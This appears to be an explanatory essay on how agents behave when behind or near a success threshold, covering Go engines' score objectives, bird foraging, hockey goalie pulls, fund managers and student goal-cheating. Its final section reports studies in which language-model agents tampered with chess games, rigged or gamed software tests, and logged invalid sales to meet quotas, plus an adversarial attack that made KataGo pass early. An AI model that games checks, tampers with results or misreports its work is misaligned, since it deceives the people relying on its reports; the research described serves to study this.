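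Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, describe a network that estimates 41 win rates for each position, one for every komi from −12.5 to 27.5. (None of them is David Wu, who wrote KataGo.) They played their training games to the end and counted the points. A game that Black wins by 7 points before komi is a win for Black at every komi up to 6.5 and a loss from 7.5 upwards, so each game gives the network a win or loss to train on at all 41 komi values. In one position, the network gave Black a 68% chance of winning with a komi of 0.5, 51% with 4.5 and 34% with 7.5.

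The program CGI used the network with an extra output that predicts who will own each point of the board. It won 67.6% of 500 games against a version with an ordinary value network. Both versions were trying to win normal games with a komi of 7.5, so the improvement came from better estimates and didn't require a new objective. With the 41 win rates but not the ownership output, CGI won 60.4%.

The network also lets dynamic komi adjust faster. The program looks up the komi that would bring its win rate back to between 45% and 55%, instead of changing komi one point at a time. It then moves komi part of the way there, by a smaller fraction as the game goes on. Wu and colleagues tested this against an older version of CGI, with CGI playing White and giving one to four handicap stones. Each figure in the table comes from 250 games.

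| How CGI sets the komi | 1 stone | 2 stones | 3 stones | 4 stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dynamic komi | 74.0% | 50.0% | 30.4% | 10.8% |
| Average playout score | 76.0% | 58.0% | 38.0% | 22.0% |
| Win rate, one point at a time | 71.6% | 46.8% | 30.4% | 9.2% |
| Looked up from the 41 win rates | 80.0% | 57.2% | 41.6% | 18.4% |

The margins of error are mostly between 4 and 6 percentage points, so the table doesn't show which of the two best methods is stronger. Both did better than no dynamic komi at handicaps of three and four stones. In even games, the win rate was 83.2% with the new method and 80.8% without dynamic komi, a difference too small to show an improvement.

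Baudiš's best method, adjusting komi one point at a time to follow the win rate, didn't help CGI at all. Wu and colleagues explain that one-point steps were too slow because their network's win rate changes sharply with komi, while a win rate from playouts changes slowly. So a method of moving the threshold can work in one engine and fail in another that has the same objective but evaluates positions differently.

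### Averaging over a range of thresholds

The S-shaped curve that SAI's network predicts for each position also gives the chance of winning with any number of bonus or penalty points. To teach the network about unusual margins, Morandin and colleagues sometimes restarted a training game from the middle with a new komi that made the position even.

SAI can maximise its ordinary win rate or an average of its win rates over a range of komi values. Two settings, λ and μ, fix the ends of that range. Each runs from 0, the real komi, to 1, a komi that makes the position look even. With both at 0, SAI considers only its ordinary win rate, and with both at 1, it always plays as if the game were even.

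With a ten-point lead and the steepness β at 0.5, as in the earlier example, wasting a point lowers the ordinary win rate from 99.3% to 98.9%. If λ is 1 and μ is 0, SAI averages the win rate over every penalty from zero to ten points, and the same waste lowers the average by about 5.5 percentage points. This average is the chance of beating a threshold drawn at random from that range, so SAI is using the uncertain target described in the theory.

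Morandin and colleagues tested the settings on a nine-by-nine board with three strong versions of the network. The table shows White's results against a much weaker network and Black's results against the same strong network playing to win. The margins cover only the games that SAI won.

| Setting | Against the weaker network: games won | Average winning margin | Against itself: games won |
|---|---|---|---|
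| Wins only | 97.2% | 7.5 | 30.0% |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 | 96.5% | 16.6 | 11.5% |
| The same, only when the win rate is above 50% | 95.5% | 23.5 | 29.3% |
| λ = 1, μ = 0.5 | 85.2% | 28.9 | under 1% |
| The same, only when the win rate is above 50% | 90.7% | 36.2 | 26.8% |

Against the weaker network, SAI more than doubled its winning margin with almost no loss of wins. Against an equal opponent, the same setting cut its wins as Black, the harder side at this komi, by more than half. Most of the drop came from positions where SAI was behind, because the shifted threshold made it overestimate its chances and stop looking for moves that might turn the game around. Turning the shift off below a 50% win rate restored nearly all the lost wins.

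However, a shift can help a program that is far behind a weaker opponent. With two handicap stones against them and a komi of 6.5, two of the strong networks won less than 5% of their games when they maximised the ordinary win rate. Setting λ to 0.5 raised this to 12.0% for one and 22.5% for the other, but made no difference for the third strong network. At less severe handicaps, the effect was inconsistent. These results fit Baudiš's account of patient play, which helps only if the opponent is likely to make mistakes.

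Two strong amateur players also judged 40 shuffled games without knowing which program had played them. Half were wins by Leela Zero and half by SAI with λ at 1 and μ at 0, all against the same weaker network. The judges found no wasteful moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's 20 games and 11 of Leela Zero's. SAI won by an average of 16.0 points, compared with 6.3 for Leela Zero. The samples came from sets of 200 games per program, of which Leela Zero won all 200 and SAI won 194. Because the two programs used different networks, the objective may not account for the whole difference.

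In matches against people, SAI used its win-only setting. It won all three games against the Japanese professional Hayashi Kozo and four of five against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of professional strength. It won one of those games despite a six-point penalty. Morandin and colleagues noticed wasteful moves in several of the games it was winning. SAI's network had learned how the win rate depends on points, but SAI still wasted points when its search did not reward keeping them.

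### KataGo's moving reference point

For KataGo, David Wu added a saturating score term to the usual values for winning and losing. If x is the final margin, the utility is

sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

where sign(x) is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, b is the width of the board, and c sets the weight on score. The reference point x₀ is the margin that the network predicts at the start of each search. Wu used values of c between 0.25 and 0.5 at different stages of training and testing.

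With c at 0.4 on a full-sized board, the score term gives the following rewards for finishing above x₀. For comparison, one percentage point of winning probability is worth 0.02 in utility. The figures assume a narrow forecast of the margin, since averaging over a wide forecast would flatten the curve and change them.

| Points above the prediction | Worth as much as this increase in winning probability |
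|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 percentage points |
| 10 | 6 percentage points |
| 100 | 18 percentage points |
| No limit | 20 percentage points |

Re-centring keeps the curve steep around the margin KataGo predicts. If x₀ stayed at zero, an extra point would be worth about 0.12 percentage points at a lead of 40 and 0.02 at a lead of 100. With x₀ at the predicted margin, it is worth 0.67 at any lead. For a player who starts a handicap game 100 points behind, losing by 99 therefore still scores higher than losing by 100, whereas Pachi scores both the same because they are beyond its cap.

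Saturation stops KataGo from chasing huge wins. A guaranteed gain of 10 points is worth 6 percentage points of winning probability, but a 10% chance of gaining 100 points is worth only 1.8, although both gain 10 points on average. Saturation also limits the total effect of score. In the earlier example, an invasion with a small chance of a huge win lowered the probability of winning from 95% to 20%. No gain in score could make up for that, because the score term's full range is worth only 40 percentage points.

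Because x₀ moves, no single terminal utility describes KataGo over a whole game. If it gains 10 points, its next search uses the larger lead as the reference point, and it must gain more points to earn a further reward. If it loses 10 points, it tries to do better than its new prediction, without giving special weight to recovering the lost points.

The example settings in later versions of KataGo split the weight between two score terms. The first has weight 0.1 and is a wide, slowly rising curve that stays centred on an even result. The second has weight 0.3 and is a narrower curve whose centre moves with the predicted margin, staying a fifth of the way back towards zero. A point near the centre of the moving curve is still worth about 0.67 percentage points, and the fixed curve adds a little for the size of the lead itself.

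### Does the score term make play more dangerous?

When Wu announced KataGo on a mailing list for Go programmers in March 2019, he wrote that putting significant weight on score "seems to help", contrary to the lessons of earlier programs. Another member replied that this would encourage dangerous play by leading the program to start life-and-death fights, and feared that KataGo's training opponents would be too similar to it in strength to punish such play.

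Sheppard thought both sides had misread the history. Win-only programs are "content to bleed points", in his words, and sometimes lose games they should have won, yet their early success had led people to conclude that Go programs should ignore points. He described KataGo's method as the old tie-breaker carried over to neural networks, and called it risk-averse because its purpose is to keep the points the program already has.

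The formula supports him on gains, since KataGo chooses a certain gain of 10 points over a 10% chance of gaining 100. The curve bends the other way for losses. A certain loss of 10 points lowers the score term by the equivalent of 6 percentage points of winning probability, while a 10% chance of losing 100 points lowers it by the equivalent of 1.8, so the score term is higher for the gamble. The winning term is usually higher for the certain loss, as long as losing 100 points would also lose the game.

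The weight c also affects how much risk KataGo takes. The next table applies each design to the safe and wild moves used above, assuming that every engine has the correct expected margin and spread.

| Design | Ahead by 10: safe move? | Behind by 10: wild move? |
|---|---|---|
| Wins only | Yes | Yes |
| Pachi's bonus | Yes | Yes |
| Dynamic komi that makes the game look even | No | No |
| KataGo, c = 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
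| KataGo, c = 0.4 | No | Yes |
| Score only | No | No |

The safe move raises the chance of winning by 2.1 percentage points but gives up four points of margin. At c = 0.4, those four points are worth about 2.6 percentage points of winning chance, so KataGo keeps them at a slightly higher risk of losing. At c = 0.25, the weight Wu used in test games against Leela Zero, they are worth only about 1.7, so KataGo makes the safe move. The fear of dangerous play therefore has some basis at the higher weight, though here it amounts to two extra losses in a hundred games. The wild move raises the chance of winning by almost 14 percentage points, which outweighs the score term at either weight.

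### What the tests of KataGo isolate

The first version of Wu's paper, from March 2019, includes a training run that removed only the reward for score. The network still predicted the score. The program learned more slowly, as Wu had expected, because in lopsided games a search for wins alone gives the network poor examples to learn from. A move that gains points when the game is decided would probably also be good in a closer game. Wu also correctly predicted that the search would spread its visits over more moves without the reward.

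That run stopped at about the level of an expert amateur, and the comparison used ordinary games with a komi of 7.5. The final 2020 version of the paper has no run that removes only the score term. The evidence that score speeds up learning is therefore direct but limited to the early stages. Wu also warned that some of his methods might need to change in longer runs.

No published test isolates the term's effect on handicap games, although Wu credits it for KataGo's better play in them. KataGo's training also gave its network much more practice in lopsided positions than Leela Zero's did. The training games used many values of komi, included handicap games, and were played to the end without resignation. When one side was almost certain to lose, KataGo searched less on each move and gave those positions less weight in training. Setting c to zero in a finished KataGo would remove the reward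 for score from its search but would not undo what the network learned from this practice.

### Shorter wins in chess

Chess has no margin of victory, so a chess engine needs something other than score to choose between moves that are equally likely to win. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, used to play aimlessly in endgames it was certain to win. It might shuffle its pieces for dozens of moves or give up material it didn't need, because a checkmate in 60 moves counted the same as one in 10. The delay could put the win at risk, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

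In 2020, its developers added an output to the network, the *moves-left head*, which predicts how much longer the game will last. The search gives a small bonus to moves that shorten the game when the engine is clearly winning, and to moves that prolong it when the engine is clearly losing. In close positions, there is no bonus. The default settings limit the bonus to about 0.03 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), which is less than 2 percentage points of winning probability.

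The bonus works like Pachi's but is based on time instead of territory. It encourages a winning engine to make progress and a losing one to give the opponent more chances to make mistakes. However, an engine that prefers short wins may sacrifice its queen to force checkmate sooner, which a score based on captured pieces would count as a serious mistake. Which winning moves look careless therefore depends on the secondary objective.

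### When KataGo passed too early

A score term can help an engine keep only the points it counts correctly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Although amateurs could beat the first version, it won almost every game against KataGo playing without search.

The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. It took a small, secure corner and scattered a few hopeless stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and counted a huge win for KataGo. But the computer rules in these games treated the stones as alive unless they stood in territory that KataGo had made completely secure. The areas around them therefore belonged to neither player, and the adversary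 won with its corner.

KataGo's training explains part of the mistake. Wu had changed the scoring in its training games so that a player didn't need to capture dead stones inside completely secure territory, which saved many pointless moves at the end of each game. Against the adversary, KataGo passed as though its territory were already completely secure, when it still needed a few more moves to secure it.

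Some Go players objected that the adversary had exploited a technicality in the rules rather than outplaying KataGo. Whichever rules are fairer, a larger reward for score wouldn't have prevented the losses. KataGo's estimates already counted the disputed areas as its own, so capturing the dead stones appeared to gain nothing. Its large lead didn't protect it either, because the whole lead depended on the same mistake. Wang and colleagues stopped this attack without changing KataGo's utility, by adding a rule that kept it from passing until it had secured its territory.

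## People and animals who must reach a threshold

Anyone can check whether an engine's strange move serves its objective, because a programmer wrote that objective down. For a bird, a hockey coach or a fund manager, researchers have to infer what counts as success from the animal's needs or the person's pay, and then test whether behaviour changes around that threshold.

### Birds that must survive the night

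A small bird in winter can't feed after dark, so it needs a certain energy reserve at dusk to last until morning. The biologist David Stephens modelled this problem in 1981. *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity* (Lim, Wittek and Parkinson, 2015) describes a version in which the reserve at dusk follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the bird survives if the reserve exceeds a requirement R. This is the normal model again, with the expected energy surplus in place of the expected margin. If two feeding places offer the same average amount, the bird should choose the steadier one when it expects to have more than R at dusk, and the more variable one when it expects to have less. Biologists call this the *energy budget rule*.

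*Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes an experiment on small songbirds called yellow-eyed juncos, which Thomas Caraco and colleagues reported in 1980. The birds chose between a feeder that always gave the same number of seeds and one that gave a varying number with the same average. They preferred the steady feeder when they had plenty of energy and the variable one when they were running short. A bird that maximised its average intake would have had no preference.

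Later experiments gave less consistent results. Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed 35 studies that manipulated animals' energy budgets, and only 10 supported the rule, according to Lim and colleagues. The rats in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* showed half of the predicted pattern. When the journey between patches was short, they spent less time in risky patches than in steady ones. When it was long, making food harder to get, they spent equal time in both rather than preferring the risky ones.

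Many of the negative results came from larger species, which can survive a night after a poor day's feeding, so the model's threshold may not exist for them. Lim and colleagues add that even a small bird has little reason to follow the rule when it is far from the threshold. The table shows how much a bird lowers its chance of survival by choosing wrongly between an option that always gives the average and one that varies around it.

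| Distance of the expected reserve from the requirement | Survival lost by the wrong choice (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 31 |
| 1 standard deviation | 16 |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.1 |

The figures are the same above and below the requirement. Three standard deviations from it, both choices lead to almost the same result, so natural selection barely favours the right one. Natural selection here is like a search with a flat signal.

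The argument reconciles the rule with some of the negative results but makes the rule harder to refute, because any choice is acceptable far from the threshold. A fair test needs animals close to the threshold, and few experimenters can measure μ, σ and R well enough to be sure that theirs are.

Real animals may also face more than one threshold. A bird can starve during the day, so if its reserves are dangerously low in the morning, it may need to play safe even though it expects to fall short by dusk. Another bird may have enough reserves to survive but not to breed, and could reasonably gamble to get enough for breeding. Both would break the simple rule while still maximising a probability of success.

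Kacelnik favours an explanation without a threshold. Animals remember small amounts more precisely than large ones. If a feeder gives 3 or 7 seeds equally often, an animal that judges it by the amount it remembers most precisely, which is 3, will prefer a feeder that always gives 5, however hungry the animal is. Lim and colleagues object that only 8 of the 35 studies found such consistent caution, and that judging this way would also make an animal prefer a steady 5 to an even chance of 4 or 8, which averages 6.

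### People close to poverty

Economists similarly disagree about whether poverty makes people cautious, because they can't afford a loss, or reckless, because they have little left to lose. In *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025) use Stephens's reasoning to predict that people just above the level that covers their basic needs will avoid risk and people below it will take risks.

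In one study, 472 British and French adults answered monthly surveys for up to a year. Each survey offered seven hypothetical choices between a 50% chance of €800 and a certain sum, which ranged from €100 to €700. Someone who maximised average winnings would gamble against the three smallest sums and have no preference at €400. On average, participants chose the gamble 2.31 times out of seven.

De Courson and colleagues found the predicted V shape when they plotted risk taking against people's own sense of their resources. Risk taking fell as resources fell, then rose again among those who felt worst off. They did not find this pattern when they used income relative to unavoidable costs. That weakens the case for a threshold fixed by material needs, although needs differ between households and income is a rough measure of them. The subjective measure combined people's estimates of their risk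 of destitution and of losing their home or job, so a person's general attitude to risk could affect both those answers and their gambles.

### When to pull the goalkeeper

In ice hockey, the rules set the threshold. A coach whose team is losing can *pull the goalkeeper*, which means leaving the net empty to add a sixth attacker. *Pulling the Goalie* (Asness and Brown, 2018) calculates when this is worthwhile, using scoring rates from the 2015–16 National Hockey League (NHL) season. The table gives the chance of a goal in any ten seconds.

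| | Trailing team scores | Leading team scores |
|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper in place | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| Goalkeeper pulled | 1.97% | 4.30% |

A trailing hockey team that replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker triples its own chance of scoring but raises its opponent's more than sixfold. A coach who wanted the best average goal difference would never make this change. But a team earns no league points whether it loses by one goal or by two, so the extra goals it concedes matter little. At these rates, a team one goal down with one minute left has a 3.8% chance of scoring the next goal if it keeps its goalkeeper and a 10.1% chance if it doesn't.

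A trailing team that pulls its goalkeeper too early hurts its chances. With both goalkeepers in place, each team is equally likely to score the next goal, but a team with an empty net scores it only 31% of the time. The trailing team accepts these worse odds in return for a better chance that somebody scores before time runs out. Asness and Brown calculated when this becomes worthwhile by working backwards from the end of the game in ten-second steps, comparing the expected league points from pulling and not pulling the goalkeeper at every score.

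| Goals behind | Time left when pulling starts to pay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6:10 |
| 2 | 13:00 |
| 3 | 23:40 |

A hockey team that is two goals down may have already pulled its goalkeeper for an extra attacker. If it then scores with ten minutes left, it should put the goalkeeper back and pull again with 6:10 left. Like the win-only agents in the theory, it has to keep track of how far behind it is. The best policy earns about 0.05 more league points a game than never pulling the goalkeeper, or four points over an 82-game season. In 2015–16, two teams that missed the playoffs would have made them with four more points.

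Coaches wait much longer. TSN (2018) reports that they traditionally pulled the goalkeeper with about 70 seconds left when one goal down and about 100 seconds left when further behind. They now do it a little earlier. The average rose from 73 seconds left in the 2013–14 season to 97 by March 2021, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Here's why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier*. Over the same period, the share of one-goal deficits that teams erased with the goalkeeper out rose from 13.5% to 18.1%.

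That rise overstates the benefit, because a team that pulls its goalie earlier has longer to score with six attackers. Under Asness and Brown's rates, a team that pulls its goalie with 97 seconds left scores the next goal 14.7% of the time. A team that waits until 73 seconds are left scores it 13.0% of the time, counting any goal it scores in the 24 seconds before the pull. Pulling earlier therefore raises the team's chance of scoring next by 1.7 percentage points.

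The exact best time to pull the goalie is uncertain. Asness and Brown measured the empty-net rates mostly in the last minutes of games, and a team might not keep scoring at that rate for six minutes. Coaches may also pull the goalie when their team controls the puck, which would make the rates higher than at other times. But the trailing team's scoring rate with six attackers would have to be 60% lower before pulling with one minute left became about right. Earlier studies, using other data and models, recommend pulling with between about a minute and a half and eight minutes left, all earlier than coaches usually do.

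So coaches gamble when behind, as they should if only winning counts, but far too little. Asness and Brown suggest that employers and fans don't judge a coach only by wins. A coach who pulls the goalkeeper with ten minutes left and loses 5–0 gets blamed, while one who loses 2–1 after a late pull seems unlucky. If that is right, the team has a win-only objective but its coach has a graded one, in which a heavy defeat is worse than a narrow one. Caution would then be sensible for the coach even though it makes the team less likely to win.

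### Fund managers at mid-year

Mutual fund managers also have a threshold to reach. *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, by Keith Brown and Laura Starks in strategy+business, describes a typical scheme in which a manager earns a bonus of 100% of salary for finishing in the top quarter of similar funds, 50% for the next quarter and nothing below the median. Investors add to the incentive by moving money into the best funds without withdrawing much from the worst. A manager who is below the median in July therefore has little to lose by taking more risk.

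Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested this on 334 American growth funds. Each year, they classed funds with below-median returns at mid-year as losers. They then divided the volatility of each fund's returns later in the year by its volatility earlier in the year, and counted the losers whose ratio was above the median. If performance had no effect on risk, these losers would make up a quarter of all funds. Their share rose from 22.4% in 1980–82 to 31.2% in 1989–91, which means that 62% of losers in those later years raised their risk by more than the typical fund.

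Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, studied 230 funds from 1985 to 1995 and found that the effect disappeared when he measured volatility from daily returns. Half a year has only six monthly returns, too few to estimate volatility well, but more than 120 daily ones. The monthly estimates were also biased, because a fund's returns are correlated from one day to the next. Busse could reproduce the original result by combining his daily returns into monthly ones, so the difference came from the measurement and not from his choice of funds.

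A second criticism is that the funds are not independent observations. Many hold similar shares, so their returns rise and fall together, and a few hundred of them provide much less information than a few hundred unrelated funds would. Goriaev, Nijman and Werker (2001), in *On the Empirical Evidence of Mutual Fund Strategic Risk Taking*, simulated funds that were correlated in this way but never adjusted their risk in response to performance. Judged against these simulations, the original test gave a significant result in only one of 19 years, about what chance would produce.

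It is still an open question whether mutual funds that are behind at mid-year take more risk. Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, points out that sorting funds by their first-half returns also tends to sort them by their first-half risk. Unusually high or low risk tends to return to normal, which can look like a reaction to performance. After correcting for this, he found that funds that were behind at mid-year did raise their risk.

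Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, think researchers should be watching the funds that are ahead. In their model, all managers start with as much risk as they can take, so those who fall behind can't add more. Only managers with a large enough lead have reason to change, by cutting risk to protect it. They tested this on daily returns from 1999 to 2022. Funds in the top fifth at mid-year cut their annual volatility by 0.42 percentage points more than funds in the middle did, and each extra point of lead went with a further cut of 0.63 points. These changes are small for funds with an average volatility of 20%, but they grew towards the end of the year, as expected if managers were protecting a lead.

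Funds in the bottom fifth also cut their risk, by 0.34 points more than the middle group. Neither the model nor the original hypothesis predicts this. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers with poor results fear losing their jobs, which would give them a second threshold to stay above, as a bird has when it could starve before dusk.

Most hedge fund managers earn a performance fee only when the fund is above its previous peak value, or *high-water mark*. In *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting*, Gadgil and Andrews (2024) studied confidential filings covering 10,274 fund-years (one fund in one year). Funds below the mark at the end of June were more volatile in the second half of the year, as one would expect if their managers were trying to reach it. The standard deviation of their monthly returns was 0.2 percentage points higher than that of other funds, compared with an average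 of 4%. But the best performers also raised their risk, even though they had a lead to protect. They may have been competing for new investors, who reward outstanding returns more than good ones.

### Overstating results to meet a goal

Instead of gambling, an agent that is short of its threshold can falsely claim to have reached it. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma studied this in 154 students (*Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, 2004). In each of seven rounds, the students had one minute to make words from seven letters. One group was told only to do its best. A second had a goal of nine words a round, which only the top tenth of students had reached in a pilot study. The third had the same goal and earned $2 each time they met it.

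The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and reported whether they had made nine valid words in each round. The researchers left the room, and the students put their unnamed workbooks and reports in separate sealed boxes. The researchers could later match each workbook to its report because an extra round had used different letters for each student.

| Group | Overstated at least once | Overstated when they had eight valid words |
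|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 10.5% | 15% |
| Goal without pay | 22.7% | 34% |
| Goal with pay | 30.2% | 48% |

The last column counts rounds, with about 30 in each group. Carelessness doesn't explain the pattern, because students with goals overstated their results more often than they understated them, while students without goals made both errors about equally often. The evidence is weaker for the unpaid goal than for the paid one, because the unpaid goal's effect only just passed a one-sided significance test. Most students in every group reported honestly.

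A false report differs from the gambles described so far. A student who used the last few seconds to write down doubtful words, hoping they were in the dictionary, would be taking a fair gamble, because if it succeeded the student would have met the goal. Claiming nine words after finding only eight misleads the person who relies on the report, and it works only if nobody checks.

The false reports don't fit a simple calculation of reward either. The third group earned the same $2 for turning a three into a nine as for turning an eight into a nine, and believed that nobody could catch them. Yet students with goals who gave both kinds of report were, on average, closer to the goal in the rounds they overstated (7.5 valid words) than in the rounds where they admitted missing it (5.0). Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that people find a small lie easier to justify and a near miss more painful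 to admit.

*Desperation and inequality increase stealing* reports that players in a short anonymous game became more likely to steal from others when their resources fell below a set level. Only a small cash bonus was at stake.

### Losses, gains and reference points

*Prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is a rival explanation for all of this behaviour. It holds that people judge results as gains or losses from a *reference point*, such as what they expected or what they had before. Losses matter more to them than gains of the same size, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. Someone who is already losing will therefore often gamble, and someone who is winning will often play safe, even if no reward depends on reaching a threshold.

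An example shows where the two explanations agree. Suppose one person values a gain of x points at √x and a loss of x points at −2√x, while another cares only about finishing at zero or above. Each must choose between a certain result and a gamble with two equally likely results whose average equals the certain one.

| Certain result | Gamble | Cares only about reaching zero | Judges gains and losses from zero |
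|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −11 or +1 | Gambles | Gambles |
| +5 | −1 or +11 | Plays safe | Plays safe |
| −10 | −15 or −5 | No preference | Gambles |
| +10 | +5 or +15 | No preference | Plays safe |

The first two gambles can reach the threshold, and both people make the same choices about them. The last two can't, so the person with a threshold has no preference about them, but the other person still does.

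This test works only when the threshold is sharp, because an agent with an uncertain target acts as though it had a smooth S-shaped utility, which can also favour gambling below the target and caution above it. De Courson and colleagues use a similar curve for basic needs, and it bends in the same directions as the curve in prospect theory. An experimenter therefore can't distinguish the two explanations by the shape of people's choices, and has to change the reference point without changing the payoffs, for example by describing the same final sums as winnings to one group and as losses to another. The description should not affect people who care only about a fixed payoff threshold.

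Few of the studies above can separate the effect of a threshold that determines rewards from the effect of a reference point. A hedge fund's high-water mark determines the manager's fee, but it is also the fund's past peak, which is a natural reference point, so either could explain why funds below it take more risk. The same is true of the median for a mutual fund manager. In laboratory games that pay out only above a minimum score, people have taken more risk below the minimum and less above it, but the minimum is also an obvious reference point.

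Prospect theory's account of losses fits hockey coaches less well, because it implies that people who are behind should take too many risks, and coaches take too few. Asness and Brown offer a different psychological explanation: pulling the goalkeeper early will probably turn a two-goal deficit into a three-goal one, and coaches may avoid it for the same reason investors avoid selling shares at a loss.

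The unpaid goal in the word experiment comes closest to a clean test of whether a threshold matters when reaching it earns no extra money. Students given this goal received a flat $10, the same as students told only to do their best, but were about twice as likely to overstate a result.

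## Tests of language-model agents that are failing or nearly done

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a model trained on text chooses actions, such as running code or filling in a form, and reads the results before choosing again. Researchers often test these agents on tasks with a sharp threshold, such as passing a set of software tests. Like the students in the word experiment, an agent that falls short can take a fair gamble, admit failure or cheat.

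A language model acts on tendencies it acquired in training, rather than on a written objective like a Go engine's, and these tendencies may not amount to maximising the probability of success. The tests below show what agents do when they are behind, but we need further evidence to explain why.

### Losing to a chess engine

In 2025, Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish of Palisade Research put language models in losing positions against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 tampered with the game in a substantial fraction of trials instead of losing. These are *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they act. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried something similar only after the researchers told them that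 normal play wouldn't succeed.

That hint could affect the model in two ways. The model learns that its chance of winning with legal moves is close to zero, which would matter to an agent that tracks its shortfall. It may also infer that the researchers expect something other than normal play. Researchers could separate these effects by giving the same hint to a model asked only to play as well as it can, with no need to win. Testing the same models in games where they are ahead would also help, because a model that tampers with those games isn't reacting to a shortfall.

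Tampering also differs from the desperate play of Go programs, because a wild invasion is legal and the opponent can refute it. Tampering helps an agent only if its objective counts the recorded result and ignores how the agent got it.

### Tests that honest code can't pass

An honest win against Stockfish is very unlikely but possible, since even Stockfish might blunder. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes honest success impossible by altering the tests for programming tasks so that they contradict the written description of what the code should do. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different answers for the same input. The benchmark contains 103 short puzzles and 349 repairs to real software projects, each in both versions.

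An agent could submit up to ten times and received a report of the failed tests after each attempt. It was instructed to prioritize the description over the tests and to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, so any pass counted as cheating.

Zhong and colleagues tested eight models. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Honest code fails in all three cases, so the lack of an honest way to pass can't explain why the rates differ. The next table shows how the cheating rate changed with the conditions.

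| Change | Tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Conflicting repairs, GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and ask for human help | Conflicting repairs, GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Several submissions instead of one | Conflicting repairs, average of all models | 33% | 38% |

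The option to stop is the most informative of these changes. An agent with a win-only utility for passing the tests values stopping and failing equally, so the new option shouldn't affect its choice. But GPT-5's rate fell by five-sixths, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Either these models don't maximise their chance of passing, or they treat a request for help as a successful ending. The option had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

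The wording experiment is also evidence against a simple win-only account. The two loosest instructions differed only in whether they asked the agent to "pass all tests". GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting puzzles under either instruction. Removing the explicit goal made little difference, perhaps because the reports of failed tests still implied it. The strictest instruction lowered o3's cheating rate to 33%. On the original, solvable puzzles, the wording had no significant effect on performance.

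An agent allowed several submissions experiences more failure but also has more opportunities to cheat, so either could explain the rise from 33% to 38%.

Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on impossible versions of tasks that had originally been easy than on those of harder tasks. If agents cheated because a task looked hopeless, they might have cheated most on the hardest tasks instead. An agent may need to understand a large program before it can find even a dishonest way to pass its tests, so the rate of cheating may depend on how easily an agent can cheat as well as on how much it needs to.

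### Missed quotas and tempting scores

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models from several companies in eight settings, most of them outside programming. In one, the model has to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter. The valid sales fall short of its quota, but its emails contain invalid ones it could log to make up the difference. Each model faced this situation 100 times.

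The sales setting had some of the highest rates of cheating in the study. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told the models not to log invalid sales, the rate fell almost to zero. The models could evidently tell valid sales from invalid ones, so confusion about the facts doesn't explain the original behaviour, though the models may have been unsure whether the user would mind.

In another setting, the researchers told the model that the grader would give the most points for a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Models chose that answer at similarly high rates, even though the right answer was available and they had not fallen short of any target. This fits a general tendency to do whatever scores well, which would also lead models to cheat when they miss a quota.

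Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before acting, which resembles the test of giving a Go engine a more accurate search. All six models cheated somewhat more at high effort than at low effort, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. If cheating were a careless slip, more reasoning should have made it rarer. The effect varied by task. In the sales setting, more reasoning made the Claude models cheat less and made o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cheat more.

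Carelessness is therefore a poor general explanation, but these results don't establish that the agents were choosing risk instead. When a task has no honest route to success, a win-only agent would have no reason to prefer good honest work to bad, because neither can pass. Only a forbidden action could. Such a task measures how willing an agent is to break a rule, but not whether it would take a permitted gamble to reach a threshold, as the hockey coach does when pulling the goalkeeper.

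### Deadlines and repeated failure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that were under pressure as well as failing. The agents had to complete a job with either a safe tool or a forbidden one. The instructions said that both would achieve the same result, and described the harm the forbidden tool would cause. The safe tool always returned an error, with a note that the fault lay elsewhere in the system and not in the agent's request.

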